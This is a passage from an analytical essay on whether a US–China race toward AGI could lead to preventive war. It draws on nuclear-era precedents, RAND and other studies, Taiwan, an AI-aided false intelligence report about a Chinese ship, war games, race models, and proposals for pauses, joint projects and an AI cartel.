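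On these criteria, the United States has all three reasons to consider attacking a Chinese AGI project, because the two countries fought in Korea, China is autocratic, and their interests clash. China would have two of the three reasons to consider attacking an American project, because the United States is a democracy. Every non-nuclear country in Fuhrmann's survey whose facilities were attacked was a non-democracy. But his study with Kreps covers only targets without nuclear weapons, and its finding that retaliation doesn't deter attackers may not apply to countries that could destroy cities in response. Fuhrmann says the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe.

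We also learn little about individual leaders from a statistical study of countries. Whitlark, in *All Options on the Table*, argues that a leader's own beliefs explain the use of preventive force better than the balance of power does. Olmert bombed a Syrian reactor that Bush had declined to bomb, though Israel was also much closer to it, which may partly explain the difference. A change of president could therefore suddenly change the risk of an attack on an AGI project, even if the project stayed the same.

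### Do declining powers start major wars?

People expect AGI to shift power far more than a single reactor would. Research on the rise and fall of great powers covers larger shifts, though usually slower ones. Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the states that start major wars are typically dominant military powers that fear a deep and unavoidable decline. His main example is Germany in 1914, which had the strongest army in Europe but feared Russia's growth. He argues that German leaders deliberately brought on a major war while they could still win it.

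Copeland also thinks the number of great powers matters. If there are several, a declining state will attack only if it is much stronger than each of the others, because it may have to fight more than one of them. If there are only two, a state no stronger than its rival may take the risk. If he is right, the present situation is more dangerous, since only the United States and China are serious contenders in AI. However, he applies the same theory to the Cold War, when fear of decline led the superpowers into severe crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis, but not into war.

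Jack Levy treats fear of decline as one motive for war among several. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), he argues that the strength of this motive depends on how far and how fast a state expects to decline, how likely a later war seems, and whether the state thinks it can win now with acceptable losses. Leaders also differ in how much risk they will take. Writing about July 1914, he argues that Germany's leaders would have preferred a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and expected Britain to stay out of a larger one. They might have acted more cautiously had they known what would follow.

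Levy's view fits the wider record better, because many large shifts in power have not led to war. The United States overtook Britain around 1900, and Britain responded mainly by giving way in disputes over the Americas and concentrating on Germany. The Soviet Union lost its allies in Eastern Europe in 1989 and broke up two years later, without attacking anyone to prevent it. Its tens of thousands of nuclear warheads could have made a war catastrophic, but they also made a foreign invasion unlikely. A country that fell behind in AI might accept its decline for the same reason, if it trusted its nuclear deterrent.

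Famous wars give a misleading impression of how often large shifts in power end in violence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 such shifts led to 10 major wars. A historian who studied only the wars would find a shift behind each one and might conclude that shifts usually cause wars, although 95% of the shifts passed peacefully.

Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) finds that 12 of 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling power ended in war. Critics object that his list favours rivalries that became famous and leaves out many quiet ones. Neither of his two cases since 1945 led to war.

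The nuclear record also has gaps. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up, and nobody bombed any of them beforehand to stop it. That count leaves out Iraq and Syria, which might have built nuclear weapons if nobody had attacked them, and countries that never started a programme because they expected an attack. Governments may have considered other strikes in meetings whose records remain secret. Whitlark wrote in her doctoral thesis, also called *All Options on the Table*, that it remains unclear when decline leads to war, even after decades of research.

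### How far does the comparison carry?

The most obvious difference between the nuclear cases and AGI is which side had a reason to attack. The United States in 1964 was much stronger than China, and Israel in 2007 was much stronger than Syria. Each wanted to stop a weaker enemy from getting a weapon that would protect it. In the usual argument about AGI, the weaker country attacks the stronger one to stop it from getting further ahead. The Soviet Union was in roughly that weaker position from 1945 to 1949, and it chose to catch up instead of attacking.

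The history is a better guide to what the United States might do if it had AGI and China was about to get it. Burdette and Demelash think war is more likely in that situation, and in most of the nuclear cases, too, the country considering an attack already had the weapon. But American leaders were in that position twice, first with the Soviet Union and then with China, and both times they let the rival build nuclear weapons.

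Nuclear arsenals also make an attack over AGI less likely. The preventive strikes that states carried out in peacetime all hit countries without nuclear weapons. Some American officials in the 1950s and the Soviet Union in 1969 considered attacking a nuclear-armed country's programme, but neither country did so. Two cases are too few to show that the risk was low, though. If each had carried a 20% chance of an attack, there would still have been a 64% chance that both passed peacefully (0.8² = 0.64).

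The case for an attack is weaker because AI is easy to copy. Rivals may soon catch up anyway, and a victim can restore its model from a spare copy. According to Ferguson, Anthropic estimated in 2026 that rivals would match its Mythos model, which was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, within six to 18 months. By comparison, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. States have little reason to go to war over a lead that will disappear in a year, unless the leader can use that year to make it permanent.

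AGI has both civilian and military uses, as does much nuclear technology. Fuhrmann (2015), in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, points out that the technology for making nuclear energy is indistinguishable from that needed for a bomb. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor even though it was officially civilian and under international inspection. Civilian use might therefore give an AI project little protection against a frightened rival. Private ownership could make war more or less likely, since companies with business abroad may lobby against it but may also make their government's promises less reliable.

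Because AI projects are hard to observe, a rival might fail to attack in time, but the uncertainty could also push it towards war. The invasion of Iraq shows that suspicion can lead to war even when the evidence no longer supports it. In 1964, by contrast, American satellites photographed China's nuclear test site, and the State Department announced the test two weeks before it happened to soften its effect on world opinion. If the Americans had known only that China might have a bomb, they could have found it much harder to stay calm.

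Nobody has yet shown that AGI would be a decisive weapon, whereas after Hiroshima everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do. Ferguson thinks reports about the war with Iran almost certainly exaggerated AI's contribution to the American bombing, but frightened America's adversaries anyway. AI helped to find targets very quickly, yet the United States had no good response when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones. Leaders who notice this have less reason to start a war over AGI, though a convincing demonstration of a new capability could quickly change their minds.

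Fear of a large and sudden loss pushes states most strongly towards war. The United States could tolerate China's bomb in 1964 because China would have only a few weapons for years, while America already had thousands. The State Department official who advised against a strike argued that the new capability was not important enough to justify the risk. A Chinese or American leader who believed that a rival's superintelligence would soon make their own nuclear forces useless could not make that argument, and would have much less time to decide than Johnson had.

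## How likely is war over AGI, and by which route?

The nuclear record suggests that governments rarely attack a rival's weapons programme, but it has too few cases to estimate the probability of a war over AGI. Burdette and Demelash, who have made the most direct attempt to judge the risk, concluded that a preventive war over AGI is improbable, and that a state would be more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. AI could also contribute to a war in other ways, some of which need nothing more advanced than the chatbots that armed forces already use.

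### How low is a low probability?

Burdette and Demelash assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues, without trying to settle whether AGI is technically possible. They ask whether states would fight to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. They built a framework of the variables that make preventive attacks more or less tempting, and used it to analyse three scenarios.

Burdette and Demelash draw on research by Fearon, Levy, Debs and Monteiro, and Bas and Coe, in which a state's decision to attack depends mainly on how far and how fast power will shift, how well it can observe its rival, how much it would lose in a war, and whether the two sides could make a deal that lasts. The size of the shift is especially uncertain for AGI. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add far less to economic growth over ten years than enthusiasts do. A government that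 shared his view would see little to fight over, but his forecast is about the AI of the mid-2020s, not AGI.

Their findings give a large role to leaders' beliefs. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, writes that the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". But a leader who expects AGI to bring enormous growth and decisive weapons might wait if the change seemed likely to take decades, or if catching up looked easy. An attack is most tempting to a leader who thinks the gains will be huge, come quickly and stay with whoever builds AGI first.

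Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this leaves government advisers with a dilemma. Explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders readier to attack, but saying little would leave them unprepared. Advisers can ease this dilemma by also explaining what AGI probably couldn't do. A president who hears that a rival's AI may soon transform its economy, but probably won't be able to find every American submarine, has reason to prepare without panicking.

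Uncertainty about AGI could also either raise or lower the risk of war. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of its research, uncertainty might make the pressure to act early especially strong. It might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. The effect probably depends on the kind of attack. A government might order a deniable cyberattack on suspicion alone, but it would want much better evidence before bombing a nuclear-armed country.

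That difference affects how to read the study's main finding. The first version compares the likelihood of preventive wars. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares the likelihood of preventive attacks, which need not become wars, though it still calls war improbable. A reader could accept that judgement and still expect a good deal of sabotage.

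A low probability of war would refute the claim that AGI makes war likely, but it would not show that governments can ignore the danger. If a war would kill 100 million people, for example, a 3% chance of it means an expected three million deaths.

### Why the owner of AGI might be the one to attack

Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that the country winning the race would be the one to attack, whereas the usual argument is that the losing country attacks before it is too late. To help explain why, the table applies the logic of preventive war to each of the four stages of the race that CNAS describes.

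| Stage of the race | Who might attack? | Why might they hold back? |
|---|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | Either, on suspicion | Neither knows which of them will succeed, or when |
| One state is about to get AGI | The state that is behind | It would risk nuclear war because of a forecast |
| Only one state has AGI | The owner, to keep its monopoly, or a desperate rival | Both may still have nuclear weapons, and the owner has other ways to stay ahead |
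| Both states have AGI | Either, in a crisis | An attack is unlikely to restore the monopoly |

A state that is behind in developing AGI has a motive to attack but is badly placed to do it. It has to guess whether the rival's project will work and what AGI will be able to do. If it overestimates either, it will have started a war over a smaller threat than it feared. It would also be attacking a country with better AI, which might help that country detect the attack, limit the damage and recover.

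Once a state has AGI, its leaders no longer have to guess what it can do. They might have watched it break into well-defended networks or design a new weapon in a week, and they can imagine a rival using its own AGI against them. They also know what it took to build, so their spies know what to look for in other countries. Rendall and colleagues expect many governments to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but that disbelief would no longer restrain a government that had its own.

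AGI might also make an attack easier. A state with AGI could use it to choose targets, find weak points in a rival's data centres and prepare for retaliation. An operation that looked hopeless a year earlier might now look only risky. If the rival was only six months behind, the state would have to decide quickly whether to attack.

The owner would also be defending a monopoly on AGI that it already had. Psychologists have found that people often take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain of the same size. A president who had grown used to being the only leader with AGI might see a Chinese AGI as a loss, even if the United States were still safer and richer than before the race.

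The state with AGI would have more alternatives to war than its rivals. It could use its lead to get richer, strengthen its defences, restrict the supply of chips or negotiate from a strong position. To keep its monopoly by force, it might have to attack several countries repeatedly, and a nuclear-armed rival could still destroy its cities.

A state also can't go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI unless it gets one first. Suppose a state in second place has a 3% chance of attacking before its rival gets AGI, and a state with a monopoly has a 6% chance of attacking to keep it. If there is only a 40% chance that any state will hold a monopoly long enough to defend it, the overall chance of an attack to keep one is 2.4%, below the 3% for the state in second place. A close race might therefore make a monopoly, the more dangerous of the two situations, less likely.

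The two motives can also reinforce each other. If Chinese officials conclude that a United States with AGI would probably attack China's AGI project, they have a stronger reason to act before the United States develops it. On Burdette and Demelash's account, winning the race would put the United States in the position from which a state is more likely to start a war, though people who want it to win often say that a US victory would make the world safer.

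### Other ways AI could lead to war

In July 2025, Burdette and colleagues published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It supports the same broadly reassuring view, but it isn't independent confirmation because Burdette co-wrote both works.

A common worry is that AI will make it easier for governments to go to war. If robots did most of the fighting, a government would lose fewer soldiers and might face less opposition at home. This could matter a great deal in a war against a weak country, but it matters much less between nuclear powers, because the deaths their leaders fear most are those of civilians in their own cities, and a robot army wouldn't prevent those.

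AGI could also make war more likely by disrupting domestic politics. CNAS lists AGI's political effects among the ways it could change the US-China rivalry, and recommends that the US government cushion its effects on society. Mass unemployment might bring an aggressive nationalist to power, or lead an unpopular government to distract voters with a foreign enemy. Argentina's military rulers are often said to have invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 partly to distract the public from problems at home. But they lost the war and then lost power, and political scientists have found mixed evidence that governments generally start wars for this reason. A government dealing with unrest may also have less money and public support for a war.

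Rendall and colleagues are more worried than Burdette and Demelash, but they also doubt that a state would deliberately start a preventive war, partly because an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Most of Rendall and colleagues' other worries are about bad judgement in a crisis. For example, secret cyberattacks could make both sides overconfident. China might hide malicious code in American missile systems while the United States does the same to Chinese air defences. Knowing only about its own code, each government might enter a confrontation over a disputed island expecting to win.

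AI could also give leaders bad advice. It might be better than any person at spotting patterns in satellite images but still miss something an experienced diplomat would grasp at once. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy might also feed the AI misleading information, and officials who had to read thousands of AI-generated reports within a few hours would have little time to notice.

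The most dangerous kind of automation would be letting AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised to keep people in control of these decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in control, because automatic retaliation might appeal to a weaker state that was falling further behind.

These worries are compatible with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion, because a planned attack on an AGI project could be very unlikely even if AI made other crises more likely to escalate. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the effects of AGI on international relations are very hard to predict. They also think war is only one of three dangers in an AI race, along with falling behind a rival and losing control of the AI.

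### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could start without AGI, but an AI race could make one more likely because both China and the United States need the chips the island makes.

China and the United States both need chips made in Taiwan, and this has been one reason for caution, because a war could destroy the factories. American export controls weaken this restraint. If China can't buy the best AI chips that Taiwan makes, a shutdown of the factories would hurt it less and the United States more. A Chinese leader who feared an American AGI might then see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow the United States down without attacking American territory.

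But a blockade would do little to stop a project that was almost finished. It would also cut off many less advanced chips that China still needs, badly damage world trade and risk war with the United States. A blockade makes more sense if China expects AGI to be several years away and thinks the number of chips will determine who gets it.

Expectations about military power also matter. If Chinese leaders thought AGI would soon make American forces much stronger, they might invade Taiwan while they still had a chance of winning. That would be a preventive war over Taiwan, and AGI would have affected only its timing. They would have reason to wait if they expected AI to help China more than the United States, or expected the United States to lose interest in the island as it built more chip factories at home.

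Even if such a war happened, it would be hard to say how far AGI was to blame. If the chance of a war over Taiwan in the next ten years were 10% without an AI race and 14% with one, the race would raise the risk by 40%. But if war did break out during the race, there would be only about a 29% chance (4 ÷ 14) that it would not have happened without the race, assuming that the race never prevents a war.

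### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report written with a chatbot's help wrongly warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident on CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

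According to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN's report at length, an analyst at a special operations command had put the document together. Armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the document more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

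CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN didn't specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, and that the American command responsible for the region didn't immediately comment.

The boarding could have led to fighting, particularly if someone on the ship had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby. But earlier confrontations of this kind ended without a war. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched it and found none. In 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, killing the fighter's pilot. China held the American crew for 11 days,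 then released them.

The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. AI lets one analyst produce more reports and makes false ones look more convincing. A more capable model might make fewer errors, but officials might also check its work less often. In this case a check caught the error, though very late.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that people were too worried about AI escaping human control to pay attention to a mistake made under direct human supervision. He has a point, because an ordinary chatbot, an analyst who trusted it and a military ready to act quickly were enough to cause the incident. It involved no AGI, no rogue AI and no leader who feared losing a technological race.

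The AI race may still have played a part. American officials say they must not fall behind in military AI, and in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to speed up its use and remove bureaucratic barriers. Some of those barriers may give officials time to find a mistake. This danger doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and a government can reduce it without an international agreement, for example by requiring a person to check the original evidence before any operation against another nuclear power.

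### What war games can show

RAND has run the largest set of exercises about AGI crises. Rich Girven reports that over about a year his team ran 52 sessions on its Infinite Potential platform, each using one of nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders took part, logging more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasted two hours, so the average session had about 13 players.

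The exercises follow a format called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario is both an immediate crisis for American security or the economy and a sign of where AI may be heading. Someone plays the president's national security adviser and leads a discussion of what the crisis means. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another scenario, run four times, in which the players acted as the most senior members of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response.

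These exercises are a good way to find out what American officials would argue about, what information they would lack and which options they would wish they had prepared, but a poor way to estimate the chance of war. The designers choose the crisis in advance, the players have two hours, and nobody will die if they choose badly. The exercises also focus on how the United States should respond, while a war depends on what at least two governments do.

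There were also too few games to estimate the chance of war reliably. If each run of a scenario had a 50% chance of ending in war, four runs would still all end peacefully about one time in 16. Hundreds of runs would give a more precise estimate, but only of how often these players chose war in this scenario. Nobody knows how closely that matches what a president or a Chinese leader would do.

A more useful game would have separate American and Chinese teams, keep some of each side's capabilities secret from the other and let both teams attack, negotiate or wait. Designers could then change one thing at a time. If teams attacked much more often when they thought the rival was three months ahead than three years ahead, that would be some evidence about the effect of timing, though not a probability of war. The exercise CNAS has proposed, about when the United States might intervene to stop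 a Chinese AGI, could test part of this. It would provide much less evidence about whether China would attack an American project.

### Nobody has measured the probability

Surveys of AI experts don't show how likely a war over AGI is. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forty per cent of the researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Neither figure is about war between states, and people who build AI have no special knowledge of how governments decide to fight.

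A better survey would ask specialists in both AI and war to estimate the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2040 if AGI arrives by 2032, and the chance if it doesn't. The difference would be only a rough measure of how much risk they thought AGI would add, because a world in which AGI arrives early might also have a more intense race, worse relations or weaker safety rules.

The existing numerical estimates are personal judgements. Delaney's, for instance, concern whether China could force the United States to slow down by sabotaging American AI, and the confrontation he imagines might not become a war.

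The United States and China have not openly gone to war since China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives a very rough starting estimate after 62 peaceful years: a risk of war of about 1.6% a year (1 ÷ 64). This is probably too high, because the rule starts by assuming that war is as likely as peace in any given year.

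War within ten years would be more likely than not only if the risk averaged about 6.7% a year, more than four times as much. AGI could raise the risk that much if it threatened to make one side's nuclear weapons useless, and most of the danger might then fall within a few months. If AGI spread slowly, or if both countries remained confident that they could retaliate, it is hard to see what would raise the risk so much.

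## What changes if AI development leaves its present path?

Most estimates of the risk of war assume that AI development stays on its present path, with no binding international agreement. The argument's fifth premise, that rivals have no better alternative to war, depends heavily on that assumption. A government that can slow the race, share in the winner's project or live safely with a rival's AGI has little reason to attack a rival.

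### The path in December 2026

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest publicly available AI. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese companies make the best open models and are some months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI also have far more powerful models that they have not released, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). A foreign government therefore can't find out how far ahead the Americans are by testing the public models.

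China may not be running the same race as the United States. The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites evidence that the United States concentrates more on building the most advanced models and China on spreading them through its economy. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't think a moment of defeat is approaching. *Against racing to AGI* argued in 2025 that no true AGI race had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between rival companies and countries, and developers gave many leading models away. Companies now spend far more, but mostly for commercial reasons.

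The American and Chinese governments have at least started talking about AI. Trump and Xi's September summit in Washington produced a channel for AI incidents, and the two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement included this second agreement. An incident channel might have helped if Americans had boarded the Chinese ship that a chatbot wrongly linked to nuclear weapons, but it does not limit what either country builds.

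Some of the pressure to slow down comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei, who once hoped for an "eternal 1991", called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. If the American lead is about seven months, as Pimpale estimated, one 90-day wait would use up less than half of it, but several would use up all of it unless China waited too.

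On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The compact is still only a proposal. Neither it nor the talks between Trump and Xi oblige anyone to build less powerful AI, and neither allows the two superpowers to inspect each other's data centres.

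The rivalry between the United States and China could change. Mueller finds it remarkable that so many people predict dramatic technological change while assuming that the two countries will remain just as hostile as they are now.

### Does each side have to race?

Abraham and colleagues use a simple model to examine the common belief that a country must race because its rival will. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other, which can still adopt the technology, receives B. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers.

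A country therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average, and loses c, if it speeds up while its rival doesn't. If the gain is larger than c, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The table shows the results for invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25.

| What the countries do | Smaller danger (c = 10) | Larger danger (c = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Both go carefully | 60 each | 60 each |
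| Both race | 50 each | 30 each |
| Only one races | 70 for the racer, 30 for the other | 50 for the racer, 10 for the other |

Racing alone brings a gain of 20 before counting the danger, c. When c is 10, both countries race and end up with 50 each, although they would have had 60 each if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. When c is 30, a country does better by being careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race. The choice then depends on trust. In this example, each country would need to be more than two-thirds sure that the other was holding back for being careful to be the better choice.

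Because c includes the danger of war, the claim that a race will probably end in a catastrophic war is also a strong reason for governments not to race. They might still race if leaders failed to see the danger, or didn't trust each other to see it. Tan's model produces a bleaker result because it leaves out the possibility that both countries hold back.

In a second version of their model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and until it does, both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Let p be the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, C the return to each country when both are careful, and F the return to a country that races alone. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, mutual care is stable when

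C − F > ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c).

In the example with the smaller danger, the last bracket equals 10. Careful development then has to be worth about 1.1 more per round than racing alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 10 more if the chance is 50%. Slowing down therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer, which is a good reason to negotiate early. A country could also make restraint easier to sustain by threatening to race forever if its rival broke an agreement, but only if it can detect the cheating before AGI arrives.

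Abraham and colleagues say that their model leaves out a good deal. Both countries in it have the same information and payoffs. But if China mainly wants to use AI widely, it might value coming second nearly as much as coming first, and would then have little reason to race even if the United States had a strong one. Also, neither country in the model can attack the other.

Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, as in the case with the larger danger. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. On these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that even very imperfect inspections could work. But this depends on their view that racing alone is worth very little, because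 winning would bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home. If a government valued racing alone at 9, it would need to see more than a 50% chance of its rival holding back. Many people who want to race would dispute the value of 2 rather than the reasoning.

*Against racing to AGI* starts with numbers that make racing the best choice. It then lowers the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone because domination is uncertain. In the revised table, if a country's rival holds back, the country gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is still never the worse choice, so these numbers alone don't make a convincing case for restraint. The case also relies on the extra benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research, and on the claim that racing makes a rival more likely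 to race. That claim seems right, because American talk of lasting military superiority gives Chinese planners a reason to race that they might not otherwise have.

### A pause or a ban

If nobody builds AGI, the first premise never comes true, because no owner gains irresistible power. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes preventing AGI by limiting computation. The limits would start at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for everything that goes into a model's output, including its training, and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. The United States and China would each have to decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence. An agreement between them and other countries would then assure each that the others weren't cheating.

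Inspectors would mainly watch chips. Only a handful of companies design and make the most advanced ones, so a government would need the cooperation of few firms. Those firms could also design chips to connect only to approved chips, or to stop working unless their authorization is regularly renewed. Response times could show roughly where a chip is. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a message within two thousandths of a second can't be more than 300 kilometres from the sender.

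These limits would weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the leading models, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in five years (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). After twenty years, a good home computer could do the work in a day or two, though a trend like this is unlikely to last so long. The limits would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips.

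Specialists disagree about whether inspection could work. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look alike, and both are so widely used that thorough inspections would reveal military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can visit a power station without learning much about the country's army. Katzke and Futerman draw on earlier research by Vaynman and Volpe but are more hopeful about inspections for superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that stand out from ordinary ones, and point out that no economy can depend on a superintelligence before it exists.

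The disagreement is about whether a superintelligence project needs its own buildings. Katzke and Futerman accept that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. On the present path, the companies with the strongest unreleased models also run AI for the public, which fits Vaynman and Volpe's view better.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to start by building an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology they would need to stop dangerous AI development if they chose to. This is easier to agree on than an immediate ban, because a government can support it without deciding whether AGI is too dangerous. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a halt, medium under today's light regulation, and high under either an American national project or mutual threats of sabotage. These ratings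 are their own judgement, and they work at an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. They also say a halt might have to last for decades, which is a long time to maintain limits on chips.

A ban could itself lead to war if countries enforced it by bombing data centres, as Yudkowsky proposed. Katzke and Futerman think the danger of conflict might be enough to enforce a ban, because no rational state would want to race if it trusted the others not to. But a government that expected to win the race and control its superintelligence would still be tempted to cheat. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that penalties would need to be very strong and that few people have made concrete proposals for them.

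Bombing a small country that broke the ban would probably resemble the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, with the same uncertainty about what had survived. Bombing the United States or China would risk nuclear war. Force could therefore support a ban only against weaker countries, and the ban would depend on the two leading powers wanting to keep it.

### A joint project

Governments could instead build AGI together. No single state would own it, and members would have their own people inside the project instead of relying on an owner's promises. Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan to put all the most advanced AI development under one international body, but thinks it would take even more political will than his proposed limits on computation.

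A joint project would require much the same monitoring as a ban, because each member would still need to know that the others had no secret project at home. Members would also need protection against the strongest partner taking over. British scientists helped to build the first atomic bomb in the United States, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research. Britain later built its own bomb. If the joint project's data centres were all in one country, that country's government could cut its partners off from AGI in the same way, and they might have no time to catch up.

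The members would also have to decide whom to let in. An American project with European and Asian allies could look to China like a hostile alliance preparing to dominate it. Mueller suggests that even a project without China might reassure Beijing a little if the allies seemed likely to restrain the United States. That restraint would be more believable if the allies could veto how the United States used the AGI. A project that included China but left out Russia could give Russia even more reason to attack than Delaney thinks it has now.

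### Promising not to dominate

Patell and Guest consider how the United States, if it stayed ahead, could convince its rivals that it would never "trample" them. Doing so would weaken the third premise, that the owner of AGI can't credibly promise restraint. But they note that a penalty for breaking that promise may seem large today and trivial to a country with overwhelming power, and that the country's leaders may change their aims.

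Spending money to show good intentions would not help much, because a government that secretly planned to dominate the world would have even more to gain from avoiding an early attack and would gladly spend the money too. A public promise puts the country's reputation at risk, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might not care what foreigners thought. Patell and Guest find it more promising for the United States to hand over valuable assets that it would get back only if it kept its word. But the assets would have to be worth more to the United States than domination, and somebody would have to be able to keep them from a country with a decisive strategic advantage.

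A more ambitious approach is to build AI that can't or, as Delaney also suggested, won't help its owner dominate other states. Rivals would need to rule out secret systems. They would also need to know that the AI would not help design a successor without the same restriction, or make a scientific discovery that somebody could turn into a decisive weapon. Even the hardware for enforcing such limits might take several years to develop.

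Patell and Guest's best point is that a promise doesn't have to be completely believable to help prevent an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI could give a country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first and a 50% chance that it would then trample China. Together these make a 12.5% chance of being trampled. If American promises halved the last of the three chances, the total would fall to about 6%, which might be enough to make an attack seem unwise. The promises also need to hold only until China catches up.

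A US pledge meant to reassure China would have to include AI companies. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military experts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power. A pledge that bound the US government but left its AI companies free would therefore reassure China less. A pledge can also become dangerous if a later president drops it, because China could take this as a warning that the United States was about to use its lead.

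Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well. Regular access to American AI might reassure China more than a single grand promise, because Chinese leaders could see each month whether the United States was still providing it. This access would also help China catch up, which many American politicians would oppose.

### An "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe think governments can't control AI itself, so they want to make its military uses easier to recognise. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware or explain its decisions in a way people can check. Members would share military AI only with countries that followed the rules.

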